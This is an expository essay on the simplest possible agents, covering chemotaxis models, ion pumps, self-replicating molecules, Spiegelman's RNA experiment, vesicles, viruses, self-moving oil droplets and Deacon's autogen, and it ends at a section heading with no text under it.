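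The clearest evidence comes from *Azospirillum brasilense*, a soil bacterium that Gladys Alexandre and Zhulin studied. It doesn't swim towards chemicals that resemble its foods but can't be digested. Blocking the metabolism of one food stops the bacterium from being attracted to that food only, while giving it a different food stops it from swimming towards any of the others tested. Chemicals that support growth better also attract the cells more strongly. Egbert and colleagues designed several of their experiments to reproduce these results.

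In most of these cases the metabolism seems to act through a signalling pathway, so they show metabolism-dependent rather than metabolism-based chemotaxis. Two findings in *E. coli* hint at a more direct route. Cells without the known signalling machinery, but with extra CheY, still showed something like chemotaxis. Fumarate, a substance that cells produce as they break down food, also acts on the motor's switch and makes clockwise rotation more likely. A cell with plenty of fumarate would therefore tumble more and tend to stay where it was, like the simulated bacteria. In 2010 Egbert and colleagues said that experimenters had yet to test whether *E. coli* steers this way.

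In *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Egbert (2013) used another simple model and found that behaviour driven only by the environment or only by the metabolism fails to keep a bacterium alive in some situations. A receptor may respond to a chemical that is no use to the cell, while a metabolism can respond to a poison only after the poison has begun to harm it. Egbert also found that a simple switch between the two kinds of control could combine them effectively. Such a switch might itself count as a small regulator, since it would determine which response controls the cell.

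A metabolism could also improve a cell's steering without a switch. Egbert and colleagues report that adding one reactant turned a selective-stopping network into one that climbs gradients. *Behavioral metabolution*, by the same three researchers, uses their model to explore the consequences for evolution. If a cell meets a compound that opens a new metabolic pathway, its behaviour can immediately reflect whether the compound is good for it, without its descendants first having to evolve a receptor.

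### Is a regulator necessary?

On Bich and colleagues' account, metabolism-based chemotaxis is not regulation, because the bacterium's chance of tumbling depends on the amount of a catalyst that is part of its constitutive organisation. The simulated bacterium therefore seems similar to Gánti's chemoton, where a shortage simply spreads from one reaction to the next.

The link between catalyst and movement differs from the links within a chemoton, because the amounts of material in the simulated bacterium don't determine whether more catalyst causes more tumbling or less. If the catalyst suppressed tumbling, the same metabolism would carry the bacterium away from food and leave it to starve in poor surroundings. In a real cell, the direction of the effect would depend on how the molecule fitted the motor's switch, as it does with fumarate. The link is about as arbitrary as the one between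 a signal molecule and the lac repressor, even though the molecule is an ordinary product of metabolism.

The reversed bacterium shows that a system can respond wrongly without a decoupled regulator. Even the ordinary bacterium can fail, for example by wandering at random until it runs out of catalyst. The ability to respond wrongly was one reason for thinking that an agent needs a decoupled regulator, but normativity doesn't seem to require one. A regulator does allow further kinds of mistake, such as swimming towards a chemical that only resembles food.

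A flame still falls short of this. Its heat draws in air because hot gas rises, and the flame has built nothing that could have linked heat to air differently. A protocell would have such a link if it built its own motor and its metabolism acted on that motor. The 2010 model doesn't include the building of the motor, so it supports this comparison better for behaviour than for constitutive organisation.

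Bich and colleagues take the term "adaptive agency" from Moreno and Mossio's 2015 book on biological autonomy. The word "adaptive" leaves room for a simpler kind of agency, in which a system acts on its surroundings in ways that help maintain it but has no regulator to adjust those actions. Barandiaran and colleagues use "adaptive" more loosely, for any change in a system's coupling with its environment that helps maintain the system. The two groups therefore disagree partly about words. A metabolism-based swimmer would be adaptive in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense but not in Bich and colleagues'.

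### Pumping ions

Movement may not be necessary either. Barandiaran and colleagues report that Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno (2000) gave a simpler example of acting on the environment, in which a cell pumps ions across its membrane. If too many dissolved substances build up inside a cell, water flows in and may burst it. The cell can prevent this by pumping ions out. The pumps are membrane proteins that use energy to move ions from where they are scarce to where they are plentiful, which the ions would not do by themselves.

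Whether this counts as agency depends on what the pump can do. Let *n* be the concentration of an ion inside the cell and *c* its concentration outside. Ions leak in at a rate equal to the difference between the two, and the pump removes them at the rate *Pn*, where *P* is its strength:

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = (c - n) - Pn$$

With invented values of 100 for *c* and 4 for *P*, the inside concentration settles at 20. If the outside concentration doubles to 200, the inside concentration doubles to 40. To keep it at 20, the cell would have to increase *P* from 4 to 9.

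A pump of fixed strength uses the cell's energy to help keep the cell in existence. That is enough for agency by Kauffman's account and by Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno's, which look at how a system channels energy to maintain itself, but not if an agent must modulate its coupling with the environment. A fixed pump, like a membrane with fixed permeability, is a condition of the exchange that the cell doesn't alter. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the pumping cell as modulating its permeability according to what it needs to maintain itself, which suggests a pump whose strength can change.

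A change in the exchange isn't enough, because it may harm the cell. A starving cell has less energy for its pumps, so *P* falls and the cell may swell. But a pump that became stronger as ions built up inside the cell would change the exchange to the cell's benefit without a separate regulator. Like the enzyme with a built-in inhibitory site, it would combine the working part and its control in one molecule.

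The different requirements therefore pick out different candidates for the simplest possible agent, assuming in each case a protocell that already produces and maintains itself:

| What agency requires | Simplest possible agent |
|---|---|
| Using energy in an exchange with the environment that helps to maintain the system | A protocell that makes a pump of fixed strength |
| Changing that exchange to the system's benefit, by any means | A protocell whose pump strengthens as ions build up, or whose metabolism directly controls a motor it has built |
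| Changing it through a dedicated, decoupled part | A protocell that also makes a separate sensor or switch for its pump or motor |
| Changing it through a dedicated part that also responds to the state of the metabolism | A protocell whose switch responds to its energy supply as well as to its surroundings |

The second requirement seems best for agency as such. It excludes a pump that does the same thing whatever happens, but it doesn't exclude a system just because no separate part controls it. The third requirement fits what Bich and colleagues call adaptive agency, which the first agents may not have had.

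*E. coli* can't be used to choose between these answers, because it pumps ions, has dedicated regulators and responds to the state of its metabolism. Moreno's distinction between the simplest known agent and the simplest possible one matters most here, because the answers disagree only about systems much simpler than a bacterium. Free-living examples of such systems no longer seem to exist, so researchers have to build or simulate them.

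## Self-replicators and the case for excluding them

So far, the candidates for the simplest possible agent have all been protocells that produce and maintain themselves. Chemists have also built several much simpler things that copy themselves. If copying were enough for agency, the first agents could have been single molecules.

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" and defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". This covers even a photocopied page, but a self-replicator has to cause its own copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) notes that some critics took Dawkins to mean that a strand of DNA on a glass slide might start copying itself, which no biologist believes. Genes need a great deal of molecular machinery to replicate, which people tend to overlook. The examples below differ in how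 much of the copying they do themselves.

### Single molecules

*Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* describes a helical peptide (a short chain of amino acids) that copies itself without an enzyme. Shorter fragments line up along the helix, which brings their ends together, and they join into a second helix wound around the first. If the two helices separate, each can serve as a template for another. If they bind too tightly to separate, copying stops.

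The peptide constrains how the fragments join, and the reaction produces more of the same constraint. But no peptide depends on the copies it has made. When one breaks, the others don't repair it, and the chemist supplies the fragments ready-made. The peptide also has no boundary, and it binds fragments in the same way whatever the conditions. It therefore lacks both a constitutive organisation and any means of adjusting its exchange with its surroundings.

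RNA that relies on an enzyme does even less of its own copying. In the 1960s, Sol Spiegelman's laboratory at the University of Illinois studied such RNA over many rounds of copying.

### Spiegelman's experiment

Qβ is an RNA virus that infects *E. coli*. One of its genes encodes part of a replicase, an enzyme that copies the virus's RNA. The National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969* explains that an infected cell contains about 10,000 free RNA molecules of its own, so an enzyme that copied RNA indiscriminately would rarely copy the virus's. Qβ replicase copies only RNA with sequences it recognises. In 1965 Spiegelman showed that RNA copied in a test tube could still produce new viruses when he added it to bacteria without cell walls.

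Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, asked what would happen to the RNA if it only had to multiply as fast as possible. They put 0.2 micrograms of it into 0.25 millilitres of solution containing purified replicase and the building blocks of RNA. After 20 minutes at 35 °C, they moved about a twelfth of the solution into a fresh mixture of replicase and building blocks. They made 74 transfers and gradually cut the time between them to five minutes, which favoured the molecules that the enzyme finished copying first.

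After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious viruses. By the ninth, the tube contained no RNA of the original size, and by the 74th, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length. The replicase now produced RNA 2.6 times as fast, measured by the amount of material. Since each molecule was 17 per cent as long as the original, the number of new molecules rose about 15 times as fast (2.6 divided by 0.17). According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three of its genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises.

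An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that full-length RNA multiplies tenfold between transfers, and that one molecule in a million has lost a gene and multiplies twentyfold. The ratio of short molecules to long ones doubles with each transfer. After 20 transfers there are about as many short molecules as long ones, and after 30 there are about a thousand times as many. This can happen even if the missing gene was harmless, as long as copying it took time and losing it did no harm.

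Inside a bacterium, the virus's RNA needs the enzyme encoded by its replicase gene to multiply. In the tube, the researchers supplied the enzyme, so the gene contributed nothing to keeping the RNA in existence. By the autonomy theorists' definition, the gene had therefore lost its function by the time it disappeared from the RNA. Copying continued without the RNA's other functions and became faster.

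This doesn't mean that replicators always shed their functions. Mills and colleagues stressed that the short RNA was not a random fragment, since the replicase cannot finish copying such fragments. Selection preserved whatever copying required, so a replicator that has to do more to be copied should keep more of its functions.

Later researchers have built systems of this kind. In *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, the "host" RNA carries a gene for the catalytic part of Qβ replicase, and a mixture of protein-making components from *E. coli* translates it into protein. The researchers enclose the RNA and this mixture in water droplets about two thousandths of a millimetre wide, suspended in oil. "Parasitic" RNAs that lack an intact replicase gene appear spontaneously and rely on the hosts' enzyme. The droplets probably help the hosts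 survive, because a parasite can use the enzyme only if it shares a droplet with a host.

*A self-replicating artificial module-genome that generates bacterial chromosome replication system in vitro* reports a similar system using DNA that encodes proteins for its own copying. The researchers carried the DNA through five rounds, and it typically multiplied 28- to 86-fold in each. Even at the lower figure, five rounds would turn one molecule into about 17 million. Both systems do more of their own copying than Spiegelman's RNA did, but neither makes the machinery that builds its proteins, so researchers must keep replacing that machinery.

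### Molecules that make one another

In a collectively autocatalytic set, other members of the set speed up the production of each molecule, and the set can build all its members from simple raw materials. No molecule needs to copy itself. García-Valdecasas's ring of three catalysts, A, B and C, is about the smallest example.

*Origin & Evolution of Life* (2026) models how copying might emerge among interacting chain molecules. In these models, a catalyst has an active site with two portions. It can join two molecules if the end of one matches the first portion and the beginning of the other matches the second. The product is also a chain, so it may have an active site of its own and join other molecules. Whether the collection becomes self-sustaining depends on which chains happen to match.

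Unlike the peptide, such a set can replace a lost member. If all the B molecules disappear from the ring, A brings about the production of more. The members therefore maintain the set and can in principle satisfy the definition of closure. But they all do this through catalysis, and nothing in the set keeps them together. Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno think compounds could begin to sustain one another this way if a surface or a tiny compartment gathered them together.

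The set can also reproduce in a loose sense. If a chemist pours half of it into a second flask of raw materials, both halves may grow back to full size. But the chemist has to do the pouring, and the set does nothing to obtain more raw materials when they run low.

### Vesicles that multiply

A vesicle is a microscopic bubble of liquid inside a membrane. Katla, Lin and Pérez-Mercader (2025), in *Self-reproduction as an autonomous process of growth and reorganization*, made vesicles that multiply without any biological molecules. They started with small building blocks and polymer chains that mix well with water. Under green light, the building blocks attach one by one to the end of each chain and form a tail that doesn't mix with water. Each chain thus becomes an amphiphile, a molecule such as soap that has one part that mixes with water and another that doesn't. When there are enough amphiphiles,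 they gather into clusters with their tails inside. As the tails grow longer, the clusters develop into vesicles.

The researchers also added ZnTPP, a compound that absorbs green light and speeds up the growth of the tails. After 90 minutes at 33 °C, they had vesicles averaging between one and two thousandths of a millimetre in diameter. They sealed a drop of the liquid under a microscope and supplied only light from then on.

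The reaction continues inside the vesicles, so the membrane thickens and becomes crowded. Katla and colleagues propose that the crowding squeezes out some amphiphiles, mainly those with shorter tails. The expelled amphiphiles keep growing in the surrounding water until they cluster and form new vesicles.

The researchers counted the vesicles and measured their average diameter for twelve hours, in three separate runs. The number climbed steeply for the first 40 minutes and then much more slowly, as the building blocks in the lit area ran out. After about four hours the increase sped up again, which the researchers attribute to building blocks drifting in from the surrounding unlit area. The average diameter rose at first and then fell, as one would expect if many small new vesicles were forming alongside the older ones.

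The new vesicles might have formed from loose amphiphiles that had never been part of a vesicle. To test this, the researchers passed the liquid through a filter whose pores were too small for the vesicles. The vesicles left on the filter multiplied under green light, while the filtered liquid produced none. But the filtered liquid also lacked the catalyst, ZnTPP, which had stayed in the vesicles' membranes, so this comparison can't show whether the missing vesicles or the missing catalyst made the difference. The increase among the retained vesicles is better evidence that new vesicles came from older ones. In addition, 94 per cent of the new vesicles contained ZnTPP, which suggests that they received it from older ones.

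The vesicle reproduces here without any molecule serving as a template. A new vesicle may resemble an old one in the length of its amphiphiles' tails, which Katla and colleagues call a loose form of heritable variation. It is less clear that each vesicle has a parent. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) starts from the idea that in reproduction, specific earlier individuals of the same kind play the main causal role in producing a new one. The expelled amphiphiles can mix with others nearby, so one vesicle may contain material from several. The experiment shows that a population of vesicles produces more vesicles, but it does not trace any of them to its source.

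These vesicles come closer to a constitutive organisation than any other replicator so far. The reaction inside a vesicle makes membrane material, and the membrane holds the reaction's ingredients together. But the vesicle doesn't make its catalyst, ZnTPP. If the vesicles doubled in number ten times and shared the original ZnTPP equally, each would have about a thousandth as much as the first ones did. A growing cell makes new enzymes, so its descendants don't run out of them. The vesicles also have no regulator. When building blocks become scarce, the tails grow more slowly and fewer amphiphiles leave, so the shortage simply spreads through the system.

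*Synthesising a minimal cell with artificial metabolic pathways* describes a different kind of vesicle, which goes through repeated cycles of growth, division and refilling. It has pathways for capturing energy and for making a polymer and new membrane. But to keep the cycle going, the researchers regulate the supply of ingredients and the osmotic pressure, adjustments that an agent would make for itself.

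### The case for excluding them

Copying evidently requires neither self-maintenance nor any adjustment of behaviour. The peptide makes more peptides without repairing itself, and Spiegelman's RNA multiplied fastest after losing nearly everything except what the enzyme needed to copy it.

One could reply that copying is a kind of maintenance, because a gene's pattern may survive in copies for millions of years even though any particular molecule soon breaks down. Dawkins listed such longevity among the basic properties of a replicator, along with producing many copies and producing accurate ones. But the pattern that lasts is a type of molecule, and a type cannot act, for example by pumping ions or swimming. Successful copying also does not always preserve the pattern, since Spiegelman's RNA kept only 17 per cent of its original length.

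The other half of the argument is that some agents don't reproduce. Mules are almost always sterile, and so are the workers of many ant species, yet both plainly act. A defender of the reproduction requirement can answer that their cells divide. Kauffman (2003), in *The Adjacent Possible*, says that his definition fits all free-living cells "excepting weird special cases". But when a mule kicks, the whole animal acts, and the whole animal doesn't reproduce, so the defender would need some other reason why the division of its cells matters.

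Single cells provide a better test of whether agency requires the ability to reproduce. The antibiotic cephalexin stops *E. coli* from dividing but not from growing, so the cells become filaments up to fifty times the normal length. The filaments still swim, and they steer by chemical gradients much as ordinary cells do. If agency required the ability to reproduce, these cells would have stopped being agents even though their behaviour stayed almost the same.

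Counting such a cell as an agent because it belongs to a kind that normally reproduces would preserve the requirement, but it would make the cell's agency depend on its relatives. The bacterium counted as an agent because it moves towards food it needs, and that is as true of the filament as of a cell that will divide in twenty minutes.

Counting cases can't fully settle the matter, because anyone may define an agent as something that reproduces. But we wanted a definition that groups systems by features that help explain how they work. Defining agents by reproduction would group the peptide with bacteria because both multiply, though in very different ways, and would separate the filament from cells with the same receptors, motors and metabolism.

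### Five conditions of agency

Kauffman and the philosopher Philip Clayton make the most developed case for including reproduction. In 2006 they proposed five conditions for minimal biological agency, which they believe are each necessary and together sufficient.

| Condition | What it requires | Nearest idea in the theory of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Autocatalytic reproduction | The system speeds up the production of more systems like itself | None; reproduction is optional |
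| Work cycles | It repeatedly couples a process that runs by itself to one that needs energy | Energetic control |
| Boundaries | Something separates one reproducing individual from the next | Individuality |
| Self-propagating work and constraint construction | Its work builds constraints, which channel energy into further work | Constitutive organisation |
| Choice and action | It has evolved to respond differently to food and poison | Interactional asymmetry and normativity |

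Kauffman had earlier illustrated the first two conditions with an imaginary chemical system based on von Kiedrowski's self-copying DNA. Left alone, the reaction that joins three-unit pieces into new strands would settle at an equilibrium between strands and pieces. Kauffman's system couples this reaction to the breakdown of pyrophosphate, a small molecule that releases energy when it splits into two phosphates. This drives the system to make more strands than it would contain at equilibrium.

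Light then provides the energy to restore the pyrophosphate, and one of the three-unit pieces catalyses the reaction. To make the two halves of the cycle alternate, Kauffman adds two controls. Phosphate makes the DNA strand join pieces faster, while pyrophosphate inhibits the catalyst that restores it. Copying is therefore slow until phosphate builds up, then speeds up sharply, and restoration follows once the pyrophosphate level has fallen. Kauffman and his colleagues wrote equations for the system and report that it behaves as described.

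Unlike the simple DNA strand, the system harnesses energy, but it has no membrane, builds none of its three-unit pieces and does nothing to find more of them. Bich and colleagues would class its controls as dynamic stability, because the substances the cycle makes and uses up also switch its two halves on and off. The later list is a clear improvement because its last three conditions exclude such a system.

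The list matches the theory of autonomy except in its first condition and in the word "evolved" in its fifth. These two differences are connected, because a capacity to choose food over poison can evolve by natural selection only in something that reproduces with inherited variation. If the capacity must have evolved, the system's past must include reproduction.

The requirement that the choosing must have evolved is harder to justify. Egbert and colleagues' simulated bacteria moved away from a poison for which they had no sensor, because the poison slowed the metabolism that controlled their swimming. If a chemist built such a cell, it would respond differently to food and poison from its first day. Clayton and Kauffman's conditions exclude it because it did not evolve, much as Millikan's theory of functions would deny it any norms. If we drop the word "evolved" and change "reproducing individual"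 to "individual", the other four conditions can describe this cell without mentioning reproduction.

Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno offer a better account of why agents and reproduction go together. They regard self-reproduction as a special form of self-production. A self-producing system may grow until it divides, so such systems tend to reproduce. This explains why nearly all the agents we know of come from lineages that reproduce, without making reproduction part of what an agent is.

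### Where agents come from and what they are

Some people go further than Clayton and Kauffman and hold that "agent" and "replicator" describe the same thing. They argue that an agent has to persist, and that over long periods only things that copy themselves persist. They also argue that a replicator has to control some of its surroundings to get copied. On this view, we call something a "replicator" when we are thinking about how it gets copied and an "agent" when we are thinking about what it controls.

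This combines the historical claim that all known agents arose through the evolution of things that reproduced with the constitutive claim that replicating is part of what makes something an agent. The historical claim is very well supported for living things, whether or not the first reproducing systems were molecules. Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno accept a version of it, since they argue that only systems that produce new units could have accumulated innovations over many generations and so given rise to life.

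The constitutive claim doesn't follow. An agent has to last long enough to act, which may be only an hour, and it can do this by repairing itself, as the cephalexin-treated bacterium does. Conversely, Spiegelman's RNA replicated without controlling its surroundings, unless fitting an enzyme well counts as control. But by that standard a key controls its lock, and control no longer distinguishes agents from anything else.

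A lineage of RNA molecules can seem more like an agent than a single molecule does, because the lineage can adapt. Spiegelman's group repeated the experiment with a little ethidium bromide, which partly blocks the copying of RNA. After 25 transfers, the RNA had acquired three mutations and copied better in the presence of the drug. This happened because molecules that happened to be less affected left more copies, not because any molecule changed its behaviour when it met the drug. A bacterium that meets a poison can turn away during its own lifetime, and then go back to swimming as before.

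Dawkins's theory distinguishes replicating from acting. Besides replicators, it includes "vehicles", which interact with the environment in ways that help the replicators multiply. An organism is the standard example. The vehicle does most of what we would call acting. For example, a gene can get copied very successfully because the animal that carries it runs fast.

Biologists nevertheless often write about genes as if they had interests and strategies. Godfrey-Smith objects that this habit encourages people to see plots and reasons behind every outcome of evolution, when they could ask what would happen to a given mutation in a given population. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends the habit in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), which collects reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book and his replies to them. Dennett thinks it helps biologists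 reason about, for example, the contest between "jumping genes", which insert copies of themselves around the genome, and the genes that suppress them. He also denies there is a principled line between real agents and things we merely treat as agents, and points out that Godfrey-Smith uses similar language himself.

Dennett may well be right that the language is useful. Someone who imagined that Spiegelman's RNA "wanted" to be copied quickly would have predicted that it would shorten. But the simple calculation about doubling ratios gives the same prediction, along with a rough estimate of how many transfers it will take. More importantly for minimal agency, this use of "agent" would not help us find the mechanism that separates a bacterium from RNA, because it applies to both.

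### Viruses

A virus does more than the RNA in Spiegelman's tubes. It has a protein coat, and its genes encode proteins that help it enter cells and multiply. But it makes none of these proteins itself. A retrovirus, such as HIV, causes an infected cell to copy the viral RNA into the cell's own DNA. The cell later uses this DNA to make new viral RNA and coat proteins. Godfrey-Smith points out that, apart from accidental recycling, no part of the new virus was ever part of the old one. He calls this "formal reproduction", because the parent determines its offspring's form without supplying any of the material.

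The philosopher James Griesemer holds that offspring must be made from parts of their parents, which would mean that retroviruses such as HIV don't reproduce. Godfrey-Smith rejects this requirement because retroviruses clearly evolve by natural selection. On Griesemer's criterion, Katla and colleagues' vesicles would be closer to reproducing than HIV is, because they grow from material that older vesicles have expelled. A system can therefore be good at evolving while contributing almost nothing to its own production.

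Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three sorts of reproducer. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, makes its offspring with its own machinery, given energy and raw materials from outside. A collective reproducer, such as an animal, has parts that can reproduce largely through their own resources. A scaffolded reproducer, such as a gene, a virus or Spiegelman's RNA, depends on machinery that belongs to something else.

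A 2026 proposal extends the last idea to "scaffolded agents", which would pursue a goal using machinery that isn't their own. The proposal distinguishes this from ordinary tool use because a person who needs a hammer can look for one or use a stone instead, while a virus drifts until it happens to touch the right kind of cell and can use nothing else. The virus resembles a goal without most of the means to pursue it. One difficulty is that a door handle also depends on something outside it, a hand, and fits it well. To exclude the door handle, we have to say what makes a goal the virus's own.

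An organism can depend on others and still be an agent, so dependence alone doesn't disqualify a virus. A tapeworm, for example, has no gut and lives on food its host has digested, but it builds and repairs its own body and moves with its own muscles. A virus relies on its host to do the building as well as to provide food.

The strongest candidate among viruses may be lambda, which infects *E. coli*. Lambda can insert its DNA into the bacterium's and lie dormant for many generations, while the bacterium copies the viral DNA along with its own. A repressor protein encoded by the virus keeps most of the viral genes switched off. Serious damage to the bacterium's DNA sets off a reaction that cuts the repressor in two. The viral genes then switch on, and the cell makes new viruses and bursts.

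This switch closely resembles the lac operon. It responds to a specific change, it doesn't depend on how fast the cell is making repressors, and it moves the cell from one way of working to another. But lambda doesn't meet Bich and colleagues' first requirement, that a system produce its own regulator. The cell produces the regulator, and the switch destroys the cell. Lambda could plausibly count as an agent if agency required only regulation in pursuit of some outcome.

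Whether the bursting of the cell counts as a success depends on where norms come from. It is a success by Millikan's standard, because selection favoured lambda viruses that left a damaged host in time, but a failure by the standard of self-maintenance, because it destroys the only system present that was maintaining itself. The theory of autonomy therefore implies fairly clearly that lambda is a source of regulation inside an agent rather than a dependent agent, and that while lambda lies dormant, the agent is the bacterium.

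## Oil droplets, autogens and simulated protocells

Unlike the lambda virus, which has a regulator but needs a bacterium to build all its parts, some oil droplets have no genes, proteins or switches. Reactions on their surface still make them swim. In 2007 Martin Hanczyc, Taro Toyota and colleagues reported that droplets of nitrobenzene, an oil, moved through water by themselves and followed chemical gradients. *Towards an enactive origin of life* (Virgo, 2016) presents work on these droplets as an example of research on self-production before life.

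### How a droplet swims

The oil contains a fuel, oleic anhydride, and the water around it is strongly alkaline. Where the two meet, hydrolysis (splitting by water) turns each fuel molecule into two soap-like molecules, which gather at the surface and lower its tension. Movement then follows in four steps:

1. One part of the surface makes more of the soap than the rest, either by chance or because the water on that side is more alkaline.
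2. The surface flows away from that part, because liquid surfaces flow from low tension to high. Physicists call this Marangoni flow.
3. The moving surface drags the nearby water backwards, which pushes the droplet forwards. The part that reacts fastest is now at the front.
4. The oil inside circulates and carries fresh fuel to the front, so the reaction stays fastest there.

Hanczyc (2014) reports in *Droplets* that such a droplet can keep moving for minutes or hours, until it runs out of fuel or its waste slows the reaction. It tends to move away from that waste. If the water is more alkaline on one side, the droplet moves toward that side.

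Other moving droplets have no reaction and move only while a gradient outside them lasts, which Hanczyc compares to a ball rolling downhill. Such droplets have navigated mazes, so even an impressive path is little evidence of what produced it.

Other droplets carry a catalyst and take their fuel from the water. Toyota and colleagues described one such system in 2009, which Virgo also includes. The droplets were 10 to 140 micrometres wide and at first moved at 3 to 40 micrometres per second. Waste collected in small drops at the rear, which broke off and dissolved within seconds. If waste covered the whole surface, the droplet stopped. Hanczyc thinks such a droplet could in principle move indefinitely if someone kept supplying fuel and removing waste, because the catalyst isn't used up.

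Hanczyc and colleagues also fuelled droplets with an unpurified mixture of products formed from hydrogen cyanide, a chemical that may have been common before life began. These droplets moved and followed gradients too, although the mixture probably contained substances that hindered movement as well as some that helped it. Hanczyc nevertheless considers droplets unlikely to have been the direct ancestors of cells.

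### Does the droplet benefit?

Hanczyc has argued that the droplet has a primitive link between sensing and moving, because its surface senses the surrounding chemistry and its circulating oil acts as a motor. Bich and Moreno (2015) disagree in *The role of regulation in the origin and synthetic modelling of minimal cognition*. They describe the droplet's behaviour as "physical dynamic stability", since the gradient outside the droplet directly determines its direction.

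Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, add that the alkaline water does nothing to maintain the droplet. They compare the droplet with a slime mould, a single-celled organism that crawls in search of food and leaves a trail of slime. The slime mould normally avoids its old trails, which saves it from searching the same ground twice, but it crosses them when there is no new ground left. Moving droplets also leave chemical trails that affect where they go next, but they don't start to ignore the trails when circumstances change.

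The objection is sound for the droplet itself, which stays a drop of oil in water whether or not it moves. The reaction can even destroy it. As the soap built up, some of the 2007 droplets turned into layered structures resembling vesicles. If anything benefits from the movement, it must be something other than the droplet.

### Egbert's model

Egbert (2021), in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, proposes that the self-preserving system consists of three processes, namely the reaction on the droplet's surface, the flow it causes and the resulting movement. These processes support one another and need a steady supply of energy. He counts behaviour as self-preserving if a system of this kind changes how it interacts with its environment in a way that tends to prolong its existence. If the behaviour also responds to how well the system is persisting, he calls it "viability-based".

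His computer model contains a disc one millimetre in radius in a round dish ten millimetres in radius. A precursor, *P*, reacts with *H*, which stands for alkalinity, to make two molecules of the soap-like product, *A*. The model tracks the concentration of each substance at 48 points around the disc's edge. In outline, the equations for *P* and *A* are

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = -kPH + \text{diffusion} + \text{surface flow} + \text{exchange with the water}$$

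$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 2kPH + \text{diffusion} + \text{surface flow}$$

Here *k* sets the speed of the reaction. The surface flow, *G*, runs away from places rich in *A*:

$$G = -K\,\frac{\partial \Gamma}{\partial \theta}, \qquad \Gamma = \gamma A$$

The angle *θ* gives the position on the edge, and *K* and *γ* are constants. Egbert calls *Γ* the surface tension and makes it rise with *A*, whereas soap lowers the tension of a real droplet. The flow still has the correct direction, because the model's surface moves from high *Γ* to low. Adding up the flow around the edge gives the droplet's velocity.

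In the first experiment, the droplet carried all its precursor and started some distance from a peak of *H*. It moved towards the peak but ran out of precursor and stopped before reaching it. When Egbert held a droplet in place for comparison, its reaction was slower and lasted longer, but it made the same total amount of *A*. Movement had only used up the precursor faster, so Egbert concedes that it is hard to call this behaviour self-preserving.

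He then let the droplet absorb precursor from the water. The peak of *P* lay three millimetres to the right of the peak of *H*, and the supply of both was fixed. The droplet moved back and forth between the peaks by smaller and smaller distances and came to rest between them.

The swings occur because the reaction rate depends on *P* multiplied by *H*. To use invented numbers, a droplet near the *P* peak might have *P* at 10 on its right side and 8 on its left, and *H* at 2 on its right and 3 on its left. The products are 20 on the right and 24 on the left, so the left side reacts faster and the droplet moves left, towards *H*. Near the *H* peak, *P* might be 3 on the right and 2 on the left, and *H* 8 on the right and 10 on the left. The products are now 24 on the right and 20 on the left, so the droplet turns back towards *P*. It always moves towards whichever substance is limiting the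 reaction, although it has no sensor for either.

Egbert also varied how quickly the droplet absorbed *P*. The droplet came to rest closer to the *P* peak when absorption was slow, and at the *H* peak when absorption was so fast that *P* no longer limited the reaction. In the same surroundings, the droplet therefore moved to different places depending on what its chemistry needed, much like the simulated bacteria that steered by their metabolism.

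The model shows more clearly that movement speeds up the reaction than that it makes the reaction last. With a fixed supply, a droplet held in place also kept reacting at a steady rate, but more slowly. When the droplets could use up what was in the water, the moving one made more *A* than the stationary one over the period Egbert compared. But the moving droplet ended up short of precursor in water it had already depleted, while the stationary one was still reacting on what diffused towards it. The comparison is imperfect because holding a droplet still removes one of the three processes that are supposed to preserve themselves.

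Some laboratory evidence suggests that movement and chemical reactions can reinforce each other. In *Acceleration of lipid reproduction by emergence of microscopic motion*, two chemicals combine to make a lipid, and clusters of that lipid speed up its production. The clusters also make octanol droplets move, and this movement speeds up lipid production further. The octanol doesn't react with the water-soluble ingredient, so the moving droplets are separate from the reaction they accelerate.

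### Regulation or dynamic stability?

Egbert's three processes have no regulator, since nothing in the system detects a shortage and then adjusts something else. The reaction that keeps the system going also steers it, and the direction depends on which side is reacting faster. This is dynamic stability rather than regulation by Bich and colleagues' five requirements, even though the response suits the system's needs.

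A system without a regulator could still be an agent if agency only requires changing its exchange with the environment to its own benefit. This system changes which water it meets by moving, so it arguably shows interactional asymmetry. It arguably also meets the normativity criterion if running down counts as failure, since it can run down as the stranded droplet did.

The constitutive organisation of Egbert's system is much weaker. The reaction depends on the droplet but makes neither the oil nor the precursor, and the surface flow dies away soon after the reaction stops. The system also didn't build the link between its chemistry and its movement, which exists because the chemists chose a fuel whose product lowers surface tension. Unlike an ordinary flame, the system is like one that can carry its candle towards fresh air, but it still doesn't make the structures that let it move.

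### The autogen

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has designed a system, which he calls an autogen, that would make its own structure. *The transition from constraint to regulation at the origin of life*, by Deacon, Srivastava and Bacigalupi, describes how it would work.

An autogen begins with a set of catalysts that speed up one another's production. One of their products is a molecule that tends to join with others like it into a closed shell, as the protein coats of many viruses do. These molecules build up where catalysis is fastest, so a shell is likely to form there and trap some of the catalysts. Once the catalysts inside run out of raw materials, the reactions stop and the autogen becomes inert.

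If something later breaks the shell, the catalysts spill out. In water with fresh raw materials, they start making catalysts and shell molecules again and soon enclose themselves, which repairs the autogen. If the pieces drift apart before a shell closes, two or more autogens may form from the original one.

Catalysis and shell growth would each soon stop without the other. Catalysts loose in water drift apart and use up the raw materials around them. A growing shell stops once it has used up the shell molecules nearby. In the autogen, the catalysts replenish the shell molecules, and the shell encloses the catalysts before they scatter and halts their reactions.

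An autogen doesn't need a selective membrane, because its shell can be completely closed while it is inert and completely open while it reacts. Deacon and colleagues argue that theories of self-production should explain the regulation such a membrane requires, but often assume it.

### Why two processes?

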